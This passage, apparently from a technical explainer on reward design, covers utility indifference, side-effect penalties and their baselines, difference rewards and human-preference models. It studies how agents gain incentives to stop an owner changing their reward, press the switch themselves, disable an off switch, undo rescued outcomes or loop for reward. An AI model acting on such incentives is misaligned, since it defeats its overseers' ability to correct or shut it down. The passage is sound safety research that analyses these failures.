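A transition score is also useful when the owner may replace the robot's reward function during a run. Suppose the robot is earning the level score and the owner has a button that switches the robot to a new score. The owner is about to test a stain remover, so the new score gives 1 point for each step the middle tile is dirty.

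With γ at 0.9, a clean floor is worth 30 points under the old score but only 9 under the new one, because the robot needs a step to dirty the tile. A robot that maximises the rewards it will receive therefore has a reason to keep the owner away from the button. If the new score gave 10 points per step instead, the clean floor would be worth 90 under it, and the robot would have a reason to press the button itself.

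Armstrong (2010), in *Utility Indifference*, proposed compensating an agent for such a change. In the floor example, the step on which the score changes earns an extra

γ × [old value of s' − new value of s'].

On the clean floor, the compensation is 0.9 × (30 − 9) = 18.9 points. If the robot is waiting when the owner presses the button, it gets 3 points for that step, 18.9 in compensation and a future worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The total is 30, the same as without the change. With three dirty tiles, the compensation would be 12.95.

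A score on states can't make the robot indifferent to the change and also make it act differently afterwards, even if the state records which reward function is in force. For the robot to be indifferent wherever the change happens, every floor must have the same value after the change as before. But when rewards depend only on states, the best move is towards the most valuable floor within reach, so the robot would make the same moves as before and keep the middle tile clean. A one-off reward for the transition avoids this because the robot has already received it when it next chooses an action. A score on states could reproduce that reward only if the state also recorded that the change had just happened.

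Compensation depends on accurate estimates of both values. If the designer overestimates the old value by 1 point, the robot gains 0.9 points from each press, so it has a reason to press the button. A robot that is indifferent to the change also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

### Tasks that defeat transition scores too

A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step, as R(s), R(s, a) and R(s, a, s') all do. The full version of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) examines whether such rewards can express every task, under three definitions of a task.

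- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all of these policies are optimal from the starting state and every other policy has a lower return. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- A partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The returns have to agree with every comparison it makes.
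- A partial ordering of runs of a given length. Such an ordering can express "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the subgoal within twenty".

For each definition, there are provably some tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it, and the state records only the agent's position. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state.

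In a household version of the second example, a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall and has two brushes, A and B. The owner wants to compare them, so the robot should always use one brush in the kitchen and the other in the hall, but it doesn't matter which goes where. Let k(A) be the total discounted reward for using brush A in the kitchen and h(A) the total for using it in the hall, and define k(B) and h(B) similarly. The acceptable policies earn k(A) + h(B) and k(B) + h(A). The unacceptable ones earn k(A) + h(A) and k(B) + h(B). Both pairs add up to the same number, so the two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. Adding s' to the formula doesn't help, because the robot changes rooms whichever brush it uses.

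Abel and colleagues also provide a test that finds a suitable reward if one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the test works as follows.

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The return is then the sum of these visits multiplied by the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With 8 states and 7 actions, one acceptable policy has 48 such neighbours.
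3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return and all unacceptable neighbours to fall short by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. If not, no reward does.

The requirements are all linear in the unknown rewards, so linear programming can solve the problem efficiently. If the designer may use only a finite set of reward values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for it. The test also requires knowing the exact environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

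To see how common the failures are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to specially constructed cases, but because the sets were random, the results don't show how often failures affect tasks that people want done.

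### When a reward is enough

These results bear on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that it is trivially true if the goal is one particular policy, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other.

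They define a goal instead as a set of preferences between gambles over runs. So do Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Both papers start from the four standard axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
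- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some chance of A and otherwise C is exactly as good as B.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, these four are enough. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history after it minus the utility of the history before it. This is another gain score, but computing it can require remembering the whole run.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. Let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t be a step before them. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the advantage of A over B by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that may differ between steps. Given their definitions of a goal and a sum of rewards, Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with these discounts can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

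The owner comparing brushes violates the fifth axiom. In the hall, the owner prefers whichever brush the robot didn't use in the kitchen, so the preference between A and B reverses with the kitchen brush, and no γ(t) of zero or more can reverse a preference. If the state records which brush the robot used in the kitchen, a reward function can give a higher reward for using the other one in the hall. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend enlarging the state in this way whenever preferences depend on the past.

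They also describe an intermediate case, in which the past affects how much later events matter but not which of them are better. Suppose a scratch on the floor makes all later cleaning half as valuable to the floor's owner. The robot's best choices after the scratch are the same as before, but a plain sum of rewards can't express the loss unless the state records the scratch. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that representing such preferences takes two numbers per transition, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. A plain sum suffices only under a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which fixes every multiplier at 1.

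Some ordinary instructions violate the standard axioms. Suppose the robot should clean as much as possible, provided its expected quietness score isn't negative. A noisy run scores 1 for cleaning and −1 for quietness, while a quiet run scores 0 for cleaning and 1 for quietness. An even chance of either run is better than a certain noisy run, because the even chance has an expected quietness of 0, which is allowed, and the noisy run's −1 is not. Mixing each of these options equally with a quiet run makes both allowed. The mixture with the noisy run is now better, because it averages 0.5 for cleaning and the other averages 0.25. This reversal, adapted from an example by Bowling and colleagues, breaks the independence axiom.

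*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas, because a reward can encode only goals that are free of incomparability and incommensurability. Two outcomes are incomparable if a person has no view about which is better, which is different from judging them equally good. They are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. A reward puts everything on one scale, so enough of one outcome can always make up for a loss in another. An owner may feel that no amount of cleaning justifies any risk to a family heirloom. If the designer sets the penalty for breaking it at 1,000 points, the robot will still accept a risk of just under 1 in 1,000 to earn one more point for cleaning. A larger finite penalty reduces the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero.

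## From what should a change be measured?

The gain score compares each new state with the one just before it, but a designer could compare it with another state instead. The state used for the comparison is the *baseline*. Researchers have mostly considered four:

- The previous state.
- The starting state.
- The inaction state, which is how the world would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
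- The one-step inaction state, which is how the world would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing on that step.

The last two are hypothetical, so the software has to simulate or estimate them.

### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose each step earns Φ(s') − Φ(b), where b is the baseline. If b is the starting state, each step's reward is the level score minus a constant, so the two scores rank policies the same way when all runs have the same length.

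The inaction state can change over time, for example as people track in mud, but the agent can't influence it. Subtracting its Φ therefore shifts every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking either. The agent does influence the previous state, but with that baseline the intermediate values of Φ cancel when the differences are summed over the run.

When the baseline is the one-step inaction state, the agent influences the baseline and the differences need not cancel. Suppose the robot can open a door, and while the door is open, the wind dirties a tile on every second step. Opening the door changes no tile, so it earns 0. The robot also earns 0 when the wind dirties a tile, because that would have happened whether or not the robot acted on that step. Cleaning the tile then earns 1, because the tile would otherwise have stayed dirty. The robot therefore gains a point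 each time it cleans a tile the wind has dirtied, which gives it a reason to open the door. The plain gain score would subtract a point for each newly dirty tile.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

The choice matters much more when a formula penalizes the *size* of a change, whether the change is good or bad. Designers use such penalties to discourage side effects, meaning changes that the task doesn't require, without having to list them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for a step as

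r(s, a) − β · d(s'; b),

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the new state is from the baseline and β is the weight of the penalty.

A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the robot lifts it off at the last moment. Φ is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The table compares the vase's final condition with its condition in the starting and inaction states. For the two baselines that move with the agent, the table gives the sum of the comparisons over the run.

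| Baseline | Signed score: let it fall | Signed score: save it | Size penalty: let it fall | Size penalty: save it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting state | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-step inaction state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the signed score, saving the vase is better by 1 point whatever the baseline. Under the size penalty, saving the vase scores better with the first two baselines, and letting it fall scores better with the other two.

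Neither answer is always right. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in an environment where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If change is measured from the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as a change, so the robot has a reason to take the dish away. They call this *interference*. The previous-state baseline has the same fault because it penalizes the robot for every natural change, including the movement of a clock's hands.

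The inaction baseline avoids interference because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give the robot a reason to undo its own good work, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose the robot earns 5 points for lifting the vase off the belt on step 1, the vase would otherwise break on step 3, the run lasts ten steps and β is 1. If the robot then leaves the vase alone, it loses 1 point on each of steps 3 to 10 and ends with 5 − 8 = −3. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks on step 4, it loses only 1 point and ends with 4, so the best policy is to collect the reward and then destroy the vase.

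*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the one-step inaction baseline to prevent this. The robot is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and putting the vase back counts as a second change. The robot then scores 5 − 1 = 4 if it leaves the vase alone and 5 − 2 = 3 if it puts it back.

These totals assume that the formula includes later effects. Just after the robot lifts the vase on step 1, the vase is intact, but it would also be intact if the robot had waited, so comparing the two states at that moment shows no difference in the vase's condition. If the formula ignored later effects, a robot could also put a vase on the belt without penalty, because by the time the vase broke, the broken vase would be part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate two futures in which the robot does nothing further, one from the new state and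 one from the baseline. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later step, and Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with discounting.

### How large is a change?

The distance d is easy to define for a single vase, but for a whole room, one option is to measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline b. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x. If the shortest path from x to y takes n steps, R(x; y) is γᵣⁿ, where γᵣ is a discount factor for distance. If y can't be reached from x, R(x; y) is 0. The penalty is 1 − R(s'; b).

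This penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible change. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette therefore has no further reason to be careful with the rest of the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss of reachability over all states x:

d(s'; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s'; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Take a room with two vases and set γᵣ to 1. There are four states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4.

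The measure is therefore only weakly sensitive to the amount of damage. Each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before, so in a room of a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 1/2 and breaking the last adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, since people care about some much more than others.

Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve under other reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return under Rᵢ after action a, and ∅ is doing nothing, the penalty is

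Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The formula divides this by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. The researchers generated the other reward functions at random, hoping that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary aims will usually also stay able to pursue the right one. In a small test where the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner, five random functions were enough.

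The penalty also applies to *increases* in ability, because a penalty on decreases alone would permit the agent to disable its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises nearly every Qᵢ. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases can also discourage useful changes.

### What the early tests found

Turner and colleagues compared variants of their penalty with relative reachability in five small grids. All of the methods kept the box out of the corner and avoided bumping into a person, but their results differed in the other three grids.

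| Penalty | Leaves the off switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Lets a moving pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, one-step inaction with look-ahead | yes | yes | yes |
| The same without look-ahead | no | yes | yes |
| The same, penalizing decreases only | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, inaction state | yes | no | yes |
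| Relative reachability, inaction state | no | no | yes |

Krakovna and colleagues got mostly similar results in their own experiments. With both measures, agents removed the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but not with either inaction baseline. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, agents offset their effects when γᵣ was below 1. They didn't when γᵣ was 1 and only losses were penalized, because lifting the vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty. The two groups' results differ for the off switch, which Krakovna and colleagues' agents left alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. However, Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each test, while Turner and colleagues compared variants at a fixed λ.

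That tuning also makes the methods look better than they would in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best result on a hidden score of what they really wanted, and a designer wouldn't have that score. Too large a weight can stop an agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the run, which reduces every Qᵢ to zero, so finishing earns 1 − λ and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

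Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers measured side effects against an inaction baseline, comparing the green patterns at the end of a run with how those patterns would have developed if left alone. The penalty used one auxiliary reward function, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

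In a task where new cells kept appearing, the penalized agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In three tasks without new cells, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the ordinary agent's side effects, and in the second of these it also earned less reward. A plain penalty on differences from the starting state was competitive in all three, and in two of them it reduced side effects further but lowered reward somewhat. In the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty usually earned nothing. The more elaborate baseline was therefore most useful where the world changed by itself. All these results come from the worlds the agents had trained in, so they don't show how well the agents would avoid side effects in new ones.

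### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues against the one-step baseline, even with look-ahead. In the paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

The one-step formula penalizes the agent for breaking the vase as soon as the agent opens the door, because the look-ahead predicts that the vase will break. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it would count as another change if the formula penalizes changes in both directions. A formula that measures change from the inaction state, in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact, lets the agent avoid the penalty by closing the door.

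Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action. The inaction baseline encourages both and the one-step baseline encourages neither, but the owner wants the robot only to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the two cases differ because saving the vase was the purpose of the task and letting in the wind was not. They suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that it scores the finished state instead of the act. In the ten-step example, the designer could replace the 5 points for lifting the vase with 2 points for every step on which it is intact. From step 3 onward, keeping the vase safe then earns 2 − 1 = 1 per step after the penalty, and letting it break earns 0, so the robot leaves it alone.

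Their own method rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. If the agent is n steps from a goal and would have been n' steps from it after doing nothing, the bonus for that goal is proportional to

γ^max(n, n').

With γ at 0.9, a goal two steps away in both cases contributes 0.81. If the agent has broken a vase that the goal requires, n is infinite and the goal contributes 0. If the goal would have been out of reach anyway, n' is infinite and the goal contributes 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to take the customer's sushi. In a world without randomness, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

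The exact version avoided both interference and side effects in every grid where the researchers could run it. Without the baseline, the agent took the sushi every time. The exact version ran out of memory on the largest grid, which had three boxes. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per run on that grid, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

Chance adds a further problem. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the others. To express this, the formula has to compare the actual visit with what would have happened in that same visit if the agent had done nothing, rather than with an average over both possibilities. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make that comparison outside a simulator.

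Turner discussed the door in an AXRP podcast interview, explaining that the one-step baseline allows people to react to what an agent has done because their reaction becomes part of the new default. But it treats the wind the same way, and he didn't yet know how to separate the two.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives a counterexample, a car on a winding road. At every moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the one-step baseline doesn't penalize the driver for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but it works only for driving. In the interview, Turner suggested that a good default keeps important options open, and added that this probably wasn't the full story.

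Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adapts these ideas rather than replacing them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper on agents that help others, reviews the same baselines and adopts one-step inaction, but penalizes only negative effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) extend the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. Their version accepts scores from any set of evaluators and adjusts the penalty's weight during use.

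For software agents, the designer can choose a harmless substitute for each action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) pairs sending an email with saving a draft, and deleting a database table with logging the proposed deletion. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for some listed part of the outside world, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent can't immediately and freely reverse the change. The substitutes make the baseline concrete, but someone has to list the parts of the world that count, which the earlier methods were meant to avoid.

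*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) builds a similar comparison into a learned model of the world. For each action, the model adds up how often each transition would follow if the agent took that action and then followed a fixed policy, with later transitions discounted. Subtracting one action's totals from another's removes whatever would have happened in either case. The two cases differ only in the first action, as with the one-step baseline.

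*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments, such as grids, because the agent must observe the state. The Game of Life experiments show that the method can work with billions of states, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't tested it in partially observable settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baseline for measuring impact from the baseline for judging performance. A cleaning robot that never moves has no impact under either inaction baseline, but it performs badly because it leaves the floor dirty.

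### Crediting one robot in a team

The same comparison solves a different problem when several agents share a score. Suppose two robots, A and B, look after the three tiles, and the team's score is the number of clean tiles. If each robot is scored by the change in that number, it is rewarded or penalized for what the other does.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, proposed paying each agent a *difference reward*:

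team's score − team's score if this agent had been absent or passive.

Here are three possible steps, each starting with one clean tile.

| Step | Clean tiles afterwards | Raw change, paid to both | A's difference reward | B's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleans a tile, B dirties the clean one | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| A waits, B cleans a tile | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
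| Both clean the same tile | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

On the first step, the raw change gives both robots 0, although one helped and the other did damage. On the second, it rewards A for waiting. The difference reward scores both steps correctly. On the third step, it gives both robots 0, because either would have cleaned the tile without the other. Difference rewards therefore need not add up to the team's gain. Either robot could have earned 1 point by choosing the other dirty tile.

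The subtracted term in this reward doesn't depend on what A does, so any change in A's action alters A's reward and the team's score by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls such a system *factored*, meaning that an agent can't raise its own score by a change that lowers the team's. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

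Rewarding every agent with the full team score is also factored, but that reward is hard to learn from. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment with 168 agents, in which the actions of the other 167 would obscure any one agent's effect on the score. Subtracting the score without that agent removes much of this noise. In Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), difference-type rewards clearly outperformed the shared score.

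A difference reward applied one step at a time has the same weakness as the signed one-step baseline. A robot that opened the door would still earn a point for each tile it cleaned after a gust. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) avoids this by resetting everything the agent's action affects, including later events, to a fixed null state. On the windy floor, that would include the dirt as well as the door. The resulting world doesn't have to be physically possible, because the designer only needs to calculate its score.

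*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes the *aristocrat utility*, which compares an agent's action with its average action instead of with the agent's absence. If A is equally likely to clean or wait on the first step in the table, the team's average score is 0.5, so cleaning earns 0.5 and waiting earns −0.5.

Researchers now use these ideas to train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result after removing one model. Removing the model that writes the final answer would leave nothing to score, so that model gets a mixture of team and solo scores. Another method, C3, removes or replaces single messages. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), C3 needs more computation as the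 number of messages and the length of the run increase.

Each agent's contribution can also be estimated from existing results, which avoids scoring new runs. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes *COSAC* (2026) as doing this by fitting a sum of separate contributions, one per agent. But such a sum can't describe two robots cleaning the same tile, where either one alone adds 1 point and both together still add 1. *COSAC* includes a separate test of whether adding terms for pairs of agents captures interactions like this.

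## When people rate behaviour, do they judge the states or the progress?

In most of the examples so far, a designer wrote the formula, but many reward functions come from people's choices instead. A rater watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward function to thousands of such choices. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

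The program has to assume something about what the raters were judging. A rater who picks a clip of a robot cleaning one tile of a filthy floor may like the state of the floor, the improvement, or the prospect of a clean floor soon. A different reward function would explain the same choice in each case.

### Three models of a choice

Each of the usual models gives both clips a score and turns the difference into a probability:

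P(rater picks clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of clip 1 − score of clip 2)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. The models differ in the score.

- *Partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Most work has used it since Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017.
- *Regret* is the clip's shortfall from optimal behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the best expected return after taking action a there. Each step adds V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), and raters prefer less regret. With the sign reversed, the same sum is the *cumulative advantage*, where the advantage of an action is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one.
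- *Bootstrapped return* is the sum of the rewards inside the clip plus the return the rater expects after it ends.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and each clip lasts three steps.

| Steps from the goal, start → end | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 7 | −3 | 0 | −3 − 7 = −10 |
| 10 → 13 | −3 | 6 | −3 − 13 = −16 |
| 20 → 17 | −3 | 0 | −3 − 17 = −20 |

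Partial return gives the first two clips the same score, although one robot approaches the goal and the other walks away from it. The other two models both score the clips 6 points apart, which gives a 99.8% probability that a rater picks the approaching robot. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it.

Regret and bootstrapped return rank the last two rows differently. The robot that walks from 20 to 17 does better on regret because it made no mistakes, while the retreating robot does better on bootstrapped return because it is still nearer the goal. When nothing is random, the negative of regret is the sum of the rewards plus V\*(end) − V\*(start), which is a gain score with V\* as the potential. Bootstrapped return adds only V(end), which is a level, to the sum of the rewards. The two measures rank the clips the same way whenever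 both clips start in the same state and the rater's expectations are correct.

Bootstrapped return and regret can also differ because of luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high bootstrapped return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision, so it has positive regret.

### What raters chose in a delivery game

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared partial return and regret using choices made by people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants first learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game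 or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate partial return and regret for every clip and test how well each predicted people's choices. They measured this by the average negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to the clip the person picked, so lower is better. Random guessing gives 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the chosen clip. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

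Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to pick the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. This more direct comparison shows that progress influenced their choices beyond the rewards they could see in the clips.

The researchers also trained vans on reward functions fitted to these choices. Both the regret and partial return models led to near-optimal driving with large sets of choices, but the regret model did so more often with small sets. The researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, its van did worse than one that moved at random.

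Part of the reason is that choices based on partial return can leave out information the agent needs. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. A rater who always picks the larger sum ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. The ranking would be the same if the win were worth 9, although the risky action would then be a mistake. A rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the win is worth 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the win is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always determine the optimal policies.

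Comparing equally long clips by partial return also doesn't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change which clip has the larger sum, but it can change whether the agent ends the run, as with the robot and its charger.

The game has no randomness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people were judging the quality of the decisions or the change in the van's prospects. The participants had also learned the exact rewards and practised driving, which few raters can do.

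### Raters follow the display

What people judge depends partly on how a researcher asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same delivery game and tried to move raters towards a chosen preference model. In one experiment, groups of about 40 people saw either each clip's partial return or its regret on screen. Nobody told the raters to use the number, but their choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw.

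Real raters can't be shown these scores, because calculating them requires the reward function that the researchers are trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate one of the two scores, partial return or regret, also worked, with ten people per group. But when the researchers taught the method in one game and collected choices in another, only the training in partial return carried over. They suspect that learning regret and then a new game tired people out. Changing only the question raters were asked had significant effects for some models in some settings.

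Closer agreement with a model didn't always produce a better reward function. Choices from raters trained in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than untrained raters' choices did. Raters trained in partial return followed that model closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

Most programs are designed as if raters judge by partial return. If raters actually judge by regret, a program that fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the raters' choices will learn the advantages, and its designer will use them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out how much harm this does.

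Using exact advantages as the reward does no harm, because they equal the task reward after shaping with the ideal potential, V\*. In the ten-step example, a step towards the goal earns 0, waiting earns −1 and a step away earns −2. The optimal policies stay the same whatever discount factor the agent then uses.

A learned estimate has errors, and comparing equally long clips can't reveal an error that is the same on every step. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 too high on every step. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the agent gains 1 point each time it walks back and forth, and without discounting it never reaches the goal. If the estimate is 0.5 too low, the agent loses points on every loop and heads for the nearest way to end the run. Ending the run quickly suits this task, but not one that should continue indefinitely.

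Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared an agent that treated the estimates as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. A constant error doesn't affect the second agent. The researchers predicted which agent would do better based on whether the best loop had a positive total and whether optimal behaviour ended the run. The agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was correct in 73 of those. The two agents performed identically when the researchers shifted the estimates so that the best action in each state scored zero.

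Such a shift could change the best policy if raters had actually judged by partial return. A safer correction is to extend the clips past the end of a run, where the agent stays in a finished state and earns zero. Like the remedy for imitation learning described earlier, this gives the program a fixed zero point. In the experiments, it moved the best action's score closer to zero in most states but not all the way, so some bias towards or away from ending the run can remain.

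### Raters with false beliefs

A rater must know where a move leads to recognise whether it is good. Suppose the rater in the ten-step example wrongly believes that a hidden two-step passage connects the point thirteen steps away to the goal. Under this belief, the retreating clip has a bootstrapped return of −3 − 2 = −5 and the approaching clip has −10, so the rater picks the retreat. A program built to treat the choice as based on advantages will then teach the robot to walk towards a passage that doesn't exist.

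*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes fitting two functions at once, a reward r for what the rater wants and a value V for what the rater expects. The false belief about the passage then appears as a high V at that point and leaves r unchanged. The program can separate r from V because clips that end in the same place have the same V there, so the rater's choice between them depends only on the rewards.

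This provably works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. That imagined future can be wrong, but its long-run pattern must be the same whichever clip it follows. A rater who believes a clip shows permanent damage, such as a broken vase, would violate this condition.

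In a simulation, two artificial raters judged a robot on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted it to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Clips that ended in the same square sped up learning.

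These raters were programmed to follow the bootstrapped model, so the simulation shows that the method can recover goals from such choices, but it doesn't test whether people choose this way. The method also works for raters who judge by partial return, since that is the bootstrapped model with V set to zero everywhere. But Marklund and Van Roy show that when raters judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers what they want.

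The opposite mistake, assuming partial return when raters use bootstrapped return, can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose action A has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while action B has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The rater prefers A because its total is 1 and B's is −0.5. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the program will give A the higher reward, even though B's true reward is higher.

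### Means that become ends

Rewarding an agent for value itself, rather than for an increase in value, gives it the reward on every step it spends in a promising position instead of only once. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that mixing even a little value into the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states, which can represent a delivery robot's job. While the robot waits for a parcel, it earns 0, and a parcel arrives with probability ε on each step. Holding a parcel costs 1 point per step. Delivering it earns M points, and the robot then goes back to waiting. A robot that always delivers earns an average of

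ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

per step. With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, that is 0.97. A robot that accepts a parcel and never delivers it earns −1 per step in the long run, and no policy does worse.

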